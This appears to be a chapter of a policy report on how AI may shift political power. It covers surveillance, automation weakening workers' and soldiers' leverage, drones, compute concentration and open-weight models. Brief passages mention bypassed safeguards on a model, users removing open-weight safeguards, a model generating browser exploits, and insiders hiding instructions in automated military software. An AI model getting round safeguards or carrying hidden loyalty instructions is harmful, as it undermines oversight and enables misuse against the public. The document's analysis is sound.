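At the average level of AI, the effect of weather was 0.92. At one standard deviation above the average, it was 0.69, a quarter lower. Where agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without the AI software made no clear difference, presumably because nobody could watch so much video.

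Software bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have this effect, so the results cannot be explained simply by some local governments being more modern. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Facial recognition, like the tank, reduces the number of people a government needs to control a population.

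The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half. Nobody controlled the weather, but security agencies chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought a lot may also have tightened control in other ways the researchers could not observe. News reports also miss some unrest, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

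In November 2022, some of the densest camera networks in the world did not prevent crowds in several Chinese cities from protesting at the same time against strict pandemic rules. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks. Police then traced and detained some of the protesters, reportedly using phone records and facial recognition, so surveillance still made taking part more dangerous.

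### The spread of AI surveillance

The Chinese companies in the study were about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a contract from a security agency in an area with recent unrest. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, cites a 2025 report that Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia have each spent more than $350 million on Chinese "safe city" systems, which use networks of cameras to watch public places. Governments that buy these systems can still lose elections, as Zambia's president did in 2021 and Ghana's ruling party did in 2024.

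Governments can also use AI to watch people who have fled. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* describes systems that can identify anonymous activists in exile and map whom they know. This could weaken movements that rely on organisers abroad, but the article describes only what the tools can do, and there is no study of their effects comparable to the one on China.

*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a December 2025 meeting of activists, researchers and technologists. Participants agreed that authoritarian governments were already benefiting from adopting AI early. They thought democracy movements could also use it to analyse information and handle routine work, but some worried that relying on it would weaken the personal relationships that lead people to take risks together. These views are based on the participants' long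 experience rather than on measurements.

An earlier workshop report, also called *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025), describes how activists used AI against the Russian government during the 2018 elections. They used software to search millions of hours of video from polling stations and found people stuffing ballot boxes. The government then stopped releasing election footage to the public.

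## AI and the need for workers and soldiers

Tanks and facial recognition have let governments control people with fewer soldiers and police, but rulers have still needed some people to obey orders and many more to work and pay taxes. Artificial intelligence (AI) may eventually do much of the work and some of the fighting. If it does, ordinary people could lose the bargaining power that helped them win political rights.

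### The argument and its premises

The argument is that elites shared power partly because they needed other people's work, taxes and military service, and that AI and robots will be able to supply all three. Governments could collect the taxes from the companies that own the machines. If both the historical claim and the forecast are right, elites will have less to gain from sharing power and less to fear from refusing.

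History only partly supports the idea that governments share power when they need people as workers and soldiers. Wartime conscription made governments much more likely to extend the vote, but Prussia and Japan drafted men for half a century before nearly all men could vote. If AI makes people less necessary as workers and soldiers, their chances of gaining or keeping political rights should therefore fall, though dictatorship would not be certain.

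Some invented numbers show how the incentive could change. Suppose that sharing power costs an elite 50 a year in taxes and lost control. If it refuses, it loses 40 to strikes and unpaid taxes, 15 because few men will fight for it, and 10 to riots:

40 + 15 + 10 = 65

The elite would lose 65 by refusing to share power and 50 by sharing it, so it shares. If machines take over half of the work, the elite would lose only 20 to strikes and unpaid taxes. Its total loss from refusing would fall to 45, so an elite that had not yet shared power would refuse.

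In an established democracy, the elite would also have to overcome courts, parties and elections. If the risk and disruption of doing so are equivalent to 30 a year, refusing costs

20 + 15 + 10 + 30 = 75

and democracy survives. It would be in danger if machines did all the work and fighting and made revolt hopeless, because only the 30 would remain. Much of the disagreement about AI and democracy concerns the size of that last number. Automation might reduce it too, since a coup is difficult partly because soldiers and officials can refuse to take part.

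### Three versions of the argument

The military part of the argument is older than today's AI systems. In a 2014 article, *Drones are about to upheave society*, the economist Noah Smith predicted that drones would be able to fight human opponents by themselves within a couple of decades.

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, combined the military and economic arguments. He started from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when they fear revolt and have little to lose from redistribution. He argued that full automation would reverse both conditions. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and automated policing would make protest less dangerous to the government. The rich would also have more to lose. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few on investments, voters could take far more from the few without disrupting production.

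Garfinkel relied more on the long historical record than on economic theories, which he accepted were hard to confirm. Democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and has been common for about two hundred. He estimated a roughly 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today. But the two-century rise of democracy is only one trend, and other social changes, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer.

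Even a dictator depends on officers and officials who can desert him. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that he could replace them with AI systems that follow his orders, and keep replacing those systems with exact copies of a version he knew to be loyal. Automated forces could also make coups easier, because an insider might hide instructions in the software. A leading company might also build a force of its own.

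MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will likely compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would leave governments little time to adapt. They are less definite about concentrated power, which they present as one of several serious risks.

Von Knebel (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of research on why democracies arise and why they last. He argues that democracies have survived partly because they tended to outperform dictatorships by growing faster, winning more of their wars and making better use of information. AI could help dictatorships catch up in all three. For example, Soviet central planners could not process enough information to run an economy, but planners with advanced AI might.

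Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites shared power, and puts more weight on their need for soldiers and educated workers. His method favours this conclusion because he studied transitions that leaders started or assisted and left out revolutions. He considers large-scale automation particularly likely within five to ten years, but concludes only that democracy faces a real threat, and he warns that the historical samples are small. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) is more cautious still, calling the collapse of democratic institutions a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome.

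### What oil states suggest

Some governments get most of their money from oil and need little from their people. Because nobody has observed a fully automated economy, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses these countries as a guide to what AI might do. A state that taxes wages has a reason to build schools that an oil state lacks, because educated people earn more and their taxes recover some of the cost. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to neglect their people in the same way.

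Most rich countries are a long way from this. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes and almost half from personal income taxes and social security contributions. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether these shares come to resemble those of Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 75 per cent of state revenue.

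Some argue that AI could concentrate power more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil may run out. AI that could do every job and kept improving would remove both the need for those people and the reason to develop other industries.

The analogy is also weaker because AI companies must keep spending to stay ahead of rivals' inventions, whereas the owner of an oil field does not have to keep improving the oil. If competition drives prices down, much of the gain will go to users, and there may be no single large income for a ruler to seize.

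Researchers also disagree about whether oil sustains autocracy. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been autocratic for other reasons. They followed countries over time, some from as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic.

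Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the longer record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and after about 1980, oil-rich autocracies were less likely to become democratic. This explanation plausibly reconciles the findings, but it depends on choosing a turning point after seeing the data. It also implies that the effect of a resource depends on who collects the income.

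Some rulers with oil wealth still provide for their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

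Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion when he took power in 1970, and he used public services to win people over. His subjects had bargaining power because they could fight, even though he did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced surveillance and armed drones. They add that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them when the threat passes.

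An automated economy might also resemble the small Gulf monarchies, where citizens do little of the work. Foreigners make up around nine-tenths of the labour force in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and have no political rights. Citizens receive generous services but have little say over who governs. Von Knebel suggests that such autocracies could be especially stable because they would also be popular. If so, automation might leave people comfortable but powerless. Larger countries could find this model harder to copy, because the Gulf states divide a very large income among few citizens and rely on foreign powers for protection.

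### Norway and the strength of institutions

Norway found a major oil field in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It invested its oil income in a public fund, which by 2025 was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, attributes this success to institutions that existed before the oil. Norway already had stable elections, honest courts, a capable bureaucracy and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite work by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

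Norway's experience is good evidence that institutions affect what a government does with a windfall, but weaker evidence that they could survive full automation, because the Norwegian state never stopped needing its people. Oil supplies only about 30 per cent of its revenue, most adults work, and the country still drafts soldiers, including women since 2015.

The same limitation applies to the democracies that kept the vote after ending conscription, although they show that political rights can outlast one of the conditions that helped produce them. If automation removes the other conditions gradually, voters will have years to tax the owners of AI, acquire shares in it or strengthen the courts.

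Elites may also want democracy themselves, since elections let rival factions settle who governs without a civil war. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay published in April 2026 on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a movement with enough supporters to win a war can usually win an election instead, so it has no need to fight. But this holds only while a faction's share of the vote roughly matches its military strength. A faction that had few supporters but controlled most of the armed robots could expect to win a war even though it would lose an election.

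Institutions may also give less protection once they start to weaken. Von Knebel cites research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who found that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to begin but does not help stop it. Only about a fifth of democracies that began to decline avoided breaking down.

### How many people a drone war needs

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far on whether machines can replace soldiers. Its most common attack drone carries a small bomb and a camera that a pilot uses to steer it into the target. In 2024 and 2025 such a drone cost about $500. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, and that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's attack drones missed their targets. Each hit therefore took between $1,250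 and $2,500 worth of drones, far less than the price of a tank, which runs into millions.

Even with these drones, Ukraine still needed a mass army. In January 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the country had 880,000 people under arms. Roughly 30 million people lived under his government's control, so the military participation ratio was nearly 3 per cent, not far below the 3.4 per cent average for great powers in twentieth-century wars. In 2024, as drones were spreading rapidly, Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25. A drone usually needs a crew of several people, others have to repair and supply it, and infantry still have to hold the trenches.

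Skilled specialists may nevertheless be taking over more of the fighting. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, said in 2025 that it had about 2 per cent of the army's personnel but caused around a third of Russian losses. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, which people operated from a distance. Software that can recognise and follow a target would let each person control more machines.

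Russia has shown that a ruler who needs soldiers does not have to offer them political rights. After an unpopular mobilisation in 2022, it attracted recruits mainly with money. By the summer of 2024, Moscow was offering 1.9 million roubles, more than $20,000, to each man who signed up. Ticchi and Vindigni's model allows for such payments when soldiers can trust the government to make them, which is easiest when it pays in advance.

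### Small groups or industrial states?

A $500 drone seems to meet Orwell's description of a democratic weapon, because it is cheap and most people can learn to fly it. Von Knebel therefore considers whether autonomous weapons will spread to groups outside government, which might give elites a new reason to appease the public. He adds that these weapons would also reach people who wanted to commit mass murder.

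Such an advantage can fade, as it did in Myanmar. Rebels there built their own drones from commercial parts and used them to help capture many army posts in late 2023. The military government then bought large numbers of Chinese drones and jamming equipment, and it retook several towns in 2024 and 2025. It also began drafting young people in 2024, so it still needed soldiers despite the new machines.

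Industrial capacity matters because armies lose drones quickly. Ukraine made about 2.2 million in 2024 and depended heavily on motors, batteries and other parts from China. A rebel group might assemble a few thousand, but it would struggle to keep replacing them for years or to keep changing their software as the enemy learned to jam them. Small groups can do far more damage with drones than with rifles, but in a long war drones seem to favour states with factories, or groups that such states supply.

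### Could machines hold a country?

The drones in Ukraine fight an enemy army, while a dictator would need machines to control a population. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that cheap, mass-produced smart weapons could mean that a state's military strength no longer depends on its popularity. Robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and better surveillance might make it easy to find and kill dissidents. The essay presents these as possibilities and adds that lone hackers or saboteurs might still be able to disrupt large systems.

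Readers who replied to the essay disagreed about whether force would be enough. One argued that occupying a country is harder than destroying its army, because an occupier gets little from a modern economy unless people cooperate, and insurgents can attack mines, roads and power lines. Another answered that a ruler would no longer need cooperation if robots could work the mines and build more robots. The first reader replied that no practical number of robots could protect those mines from a hostile population, unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby.

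This exchange shows that the military argument depends closely on the economic one. Governments have rarely been able to kill or expel most of their workers without ruining themselves. If an economy did not need those workers, that restraint would disappear. As long as it does need them, robot soldiers would make repression easier, but a ruler would still need the population.

Another reader objected to the essay's history because longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of armoured horsemen by about 1500, but democracy did not follow for centuries. The objection is fair, and it also applies to predictions about drones. Weapons that favour a few may not end democracy quickly, just as weapons that favoured ordinary men did not quickly produce it.

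### What AI has done to work so far

AI can now complete long pieces of work without help. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of a skilled person's work. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. If this continued, models would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year's work, in a little under two years.

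These are largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models do less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A worker whose job combines both kinds of task may become much more productive without becoming unnecessary.

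The clearest evidence of lost jobs concerns young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Employment declined mainly where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which fits Acemoglu and Johnson's distinction between the two kinds of machine. But interest rates rose and technology companies cut hiring in the same years, and it is hard to separate these effects completely from the effect of AI.

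Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much less change in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, people who used such tools saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but average effects on earnings or hours were too small to detect. Anthropic's economists reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not systematically risen in exposed American occupations, though hiring of younger workers may have slowed. These studies mostly measure the effects of chatbots that help with short tasks, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of the agents that companies began to use widely in 2026.

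Labour's share of income is more relevant to the bargaining argument because it measures how much of an economy's output goes to people for working. In the American business sector outside farming, it fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. It had been above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the decline happened before chatbots existed, so AI cannot have been its main cause. But the decline shows that workers' share of income can shrink for decades while most people still have jobs.

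### How much time there might be

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may discover promising drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case the year before in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. On this view, law, professional habits and public opposition will slow automation long enough for people to influence it. Kapoor and colleagues add that institutions will need serious reform to make use of that time.

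The main evidence against a slow pace comes from the AI companies themselves. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily judge the estimate.

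Faster research at an AI company does not mean that hospitals or building firms will change equally fast, but high profits could weaken resistance to automation. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a $100,000 robot that replaces a manual worker paid $50,000 a year. Because it could work about five times as many hours, they value its work at $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for power and upkeep, it would pay for itself in less than six months. The calculation assumes that the robot can fully do the job, and building one that can is the difficult part. If such robots existed, a company that refused to buy them would have trouble competing with those that bought them.

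Armies may adopt AI faster than civilian employers. Ukraine went from using small numbers of improvised drones to making millions of them within about two years, because its survival was at stake. The obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe may therefore keep people important as workers for longer than as soldiers.

Partial automation could leave workers with considerable power. Suppose making a product takes ten steps and machines do eight of them. If the workers who do the other two can't be replaced, they can stop all production by going on strike. Their bargaining power might hardly fall until machines could do those steps too, and then it could collapse. Until then, only the people with those jobs would have this power. A few thousand engineers and technicians who could shut down an automated economy might not use that power to protect everyone else.

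Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises predictions in which people gradually lose power without resisting. He argues that societies respond to technology before they feel its full effects, through political movements, conflict and changes in the law. The mere expectation of advanced AI could therefore cause major upheaval. He is right that many accounts leave this out, but resistance can also fail. Half a century after the Swing riots of 1830, most English farm workers still had no vote. People will probably find it easier to win a share of the income from AI, or a say in how governments use it, while employers and armies still need them.

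## Who owns, controls and uses AI

If employers and armies come to need fewer people, the people they no longer need might still hold some power by owning AI. Cheap iron probably helped ordinary men in parts of the ancient world because they could own it. Many people can afford to use AI, but very few own the systems they use. How far AI spreads power therefore depends on who can make it, keep it, use it and take it away.

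### A spear, a download and an account

A farmer who owned an iron spear kept it at home. The smith who made it could not ruin it from a distance, and a ruler who wanted to take it had to send men to the village, as Hideyoshi did in Japan.

Most people use AI through an account with a company. The model is a huge file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and it stays on the company's computers. The company can change the model, raise the price, refuse some requests or close the account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall the copies, but users need a computer powerful enough to run one.

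| | Iron spear | Downloaded model | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A local smith | A well-funded company or public body | A few very rich companies |
| Who can keep it | The owner | Anyone with enough storage | Only the company |
| Who can use it | Anyone with some training | Anyone who owns or rents suitable computers | Customers the company accepts |
| Who can take it away | Someone who comes to the house | Whoever controls the computers, though copies survive | The company, or a government that gives it orders |

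In June 2026, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw a leading AI model. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers got access back on 1 July, almost three weeks later.

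A company could also cut people off from its AI for its own reasons. Carvalho warns that leading AI companies might one day be able to disrupt a whole country, as a national strike does, by denying it software that its economy depends on. He adds that this power would be weaker if rivals could catch up cheaply.

### The cost of making a leading model

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. That is only a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs for models it released, and much of the rest paid for experiments. A competitor that learns which experiments worked can skip the others and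 catch up for much less money.

The leading AI companies are spending on a scale that few governments could match. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from a November filing that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

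Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Use is less concentrated than ownership, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers of leading models probably used less than half of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

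Computing capacity is also concentrated by country. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye worked out the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used sales records to estimate which chips it held. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity, or about eight times as much if the Chinese site is at the top of its range.

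A comparison of two sites cannot give national totals, but chip production also suggests that the United States is ahead of China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, and they expect American export controls to keep it behind.

The strongest models may never reach the public. Crónica Viva's *Anthropic usa a nivel interno un modelo desconocido superior a Mythos 5* (2026) describes a company report from August that mentions "Model 2", a system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic used internally and had no plans to release. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected governments and companies to strengthen their computer security, and offered everyone else a more restricted version, Fable 5.

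### How widely AI has spread

No earlier technology in this report reached so many people so quickly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. The economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that by May 2025 use of ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a lower base.

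Competition is pushing prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that the open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 when Moonshot released it in October. Kimi scored 55 on one widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus.

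*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other comparisons find longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for general ability and for cybersecurity, while *How far behind are open models?* separates tests whose questions are public from tests whose questions are secret:

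| Comparison | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer gap on private tests suggests that some open models score higher on public tests partly because they were trained on similar questions. All these figures also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with those models.

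### Why a few months can matter

Whether three months is a long time depends on how fast the leaders are moving. If the length of task a model can complete doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

With a lag of three months and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader's advantage is a factor of about 1.8. When the best model can complete a task that takes a person 27 hours, the follower can complete one that takes about 15 hours. If progress sped up until the doubling time was one month, the same lag would produce an advantage of a factor of 8, and the follower would be limited to tasks that take a person a little over three hours. If progress stopped, the follower would soon catch up.

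Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) did a similar calculation in September, using a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, and got 1.74. It found a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months, so the gap would have closed if both rates had continued. But METR's more recent figure suggests that the leading models may have sped up since then.

Having a better AI model matters most when people are competing with each other. A farmer who uses a phone to identify a disease in her cassava is no worse off because a bank has a better model. But a small company defending its computers against an attacker with a better model could be overwhelmed, much like riflemen facing tanks. A company might also lengthen its lead by using its best model to design the next one before releasing either.

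### Free models and expensive computers

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Suppose that each takes up half a byte, which requires compressing the model:

3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 terabytes

That is more than ninety times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes, so nearly everyone who wants to use such a model has to rent computers or buy access from a company that has them.

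In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own computers. Giving a model away can be good business for a developer with few chips, which makes open release more likely to continue than if it depended on generosity.

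The shortage will matter more as people use AI agents, which work on a task for hours. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used leading models. Even the higher figure is about one agent for every fifty people. The same memory would run billions of agents on efficient open models, but those agents would be less capable. If leading agents go to the highest bidder, a large company could direct thousands of them while most people use one occasionally.

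Smaller models can partly reduce the concentration of control over AI. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics chip matched the best models from a year earlier or less. People can therefore keep an AI system at home, much as a farmer kept his spear. But at METR's present doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, a model one year behind can handle tasks only about a tenth as long.

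### Who gains most from using AI

A tool that helps beginners more than experts could narrow pay gaps even if a few companies own it. The best-known evidence that AI helps beginners more comes from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025). Agents solved 15 per cent more problems an hour when software suggested replies during their chats with customers. The least skilled agents gained the most, while the best became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The software was trained on past conversations, so it may have passed the best agents' methods on to everyone else.

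Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 4,867 programmers at three companies that assigned an AI assistant mostly at random. Those who received it completed 26 per cent more tasks, and newer employees tended to gain more.

A larger study of programmers points the other way. Simone Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used software to detect AI-written code in millions of contributions by about 160,000 people. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced ones for 27 per cent, but only the experienced programmers produced measurably more. The researchers did not assign AI at random, and they counted contributions without judging their quality. However, the programmers chose their own work, whereas the customer-support agents all faced similar problems.

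In less routine work, people need skill to choose good questions and recognise bad answers. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse.

Beginners may also learn less when they use AI. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers completed a task with unfamiliar programming tools. Those with AI help did not finish clearly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a test immediately afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The sample was small, and the long-term effect is unknown.

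AI seems to narrow performance gaps between people who do the same well-defined job, and may widen them where judgement matters. Neither result guarantees higher pay. If a beginner with AI can do the work of two, an employer might pay her more or hire one beginner instead of two. The fall in young people's employment in American occupations exposed to AI is a reason to worry that employers will hire fewer beginners.

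### Taxing the gains

Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that AI would probably have done limited damage if it had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were steeply progressive and regulation was strong. Governments already know how to tax, and a country can use taxes to share the income from AI without building a model or owning any chips.

The main objection is political. The steepest taxes on the rich followed mass mobilisation for war, and automated armies would make such mobilisation unnecessary. Companies can also shift profits abroad, whereas Norway could tax its oil heavily partly because oil fields cannot move. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink, since governments can collect them where customers live. These taxes would be harder to avoid, but they would also fall on ordinary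 buyers unless the government returned the money.

### Owning a share

Public ownership would give people an income from AI without a new tax fight every year. Alaska has invested part of its oil income in a fund since the 1970s and pays every resident an annual dividend. But a government can still cut the payments. Alaska's dividend fell from $2,072 in 2015 to $1,022 in 2016, after the governor vetoed half the money for it.

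Owning shares does not necessarily bring control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was considering special shares that would give its founders extra votes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned about 2 per cent of the company. If founders can control a company with a small stake, the public could own a much larger stake and still have little say.

A public body can instead build its own model. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Nobody can withdraw it, and outsiders can inspect how it works. Its largest version in 2025 had 70 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so matching the leaders would take far more money. A government that matched them would also hold the power that people fear in companies, and strong courts and a free press would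 have to restrain it.

### Keeping companies in competition

Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool. Regulators can block mergers, forbid exclusive deals between cloud companies and AI developers, and make it easier for customers to switch. When Fable 5 disappeared in June, customers could turn to other companies' models, which would have been impossible with a single supplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends a geographical version of this idea, in which democratic countries divide data centres and the main stages of chip production among themselves, and many parties keep access to the best models.

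Competition is hard to sustain when leading AI models are so expensive to build. Breaking up a company does not make data centres cheaper, and the smaller companies that result might fall behind. Companies that fear losing to rivals may also spend less time testing their models for dangers. Competition protects people as customers, but ten companies competing fiercely on price could still put the same people out of work as one company would, and those people could buy little from any of them.

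### Releasing the weights

Open-weight models offer the strongest protection against losing access, because copies survive even if the developer shuts down or a government changes its policy. They also limit what companies with closed models can charge. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with little commercial market. The broadcaster works under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them.

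Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its user, whether that user is a Māori broadcaster or a criminal. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account. Epoch AI tested this danger with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The makers of the web browser Firefox publish repairs to its code before the updated program reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these repairs to find the flaws and produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

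Closed models carry this danger too, because people find ways around their safeguards, but a company that discovers misuse can close the account and repair the safeguards. The lag between closed and open models puts ordinary users at a disadvantage, but it also gives software makers some months to use better models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download similar ones. This delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than updating a browser. The case for open release is therefore strongest for models that could not help someone cause mass deaths. Developers would have to establish this before publishing the weights, because they cannot take them back.
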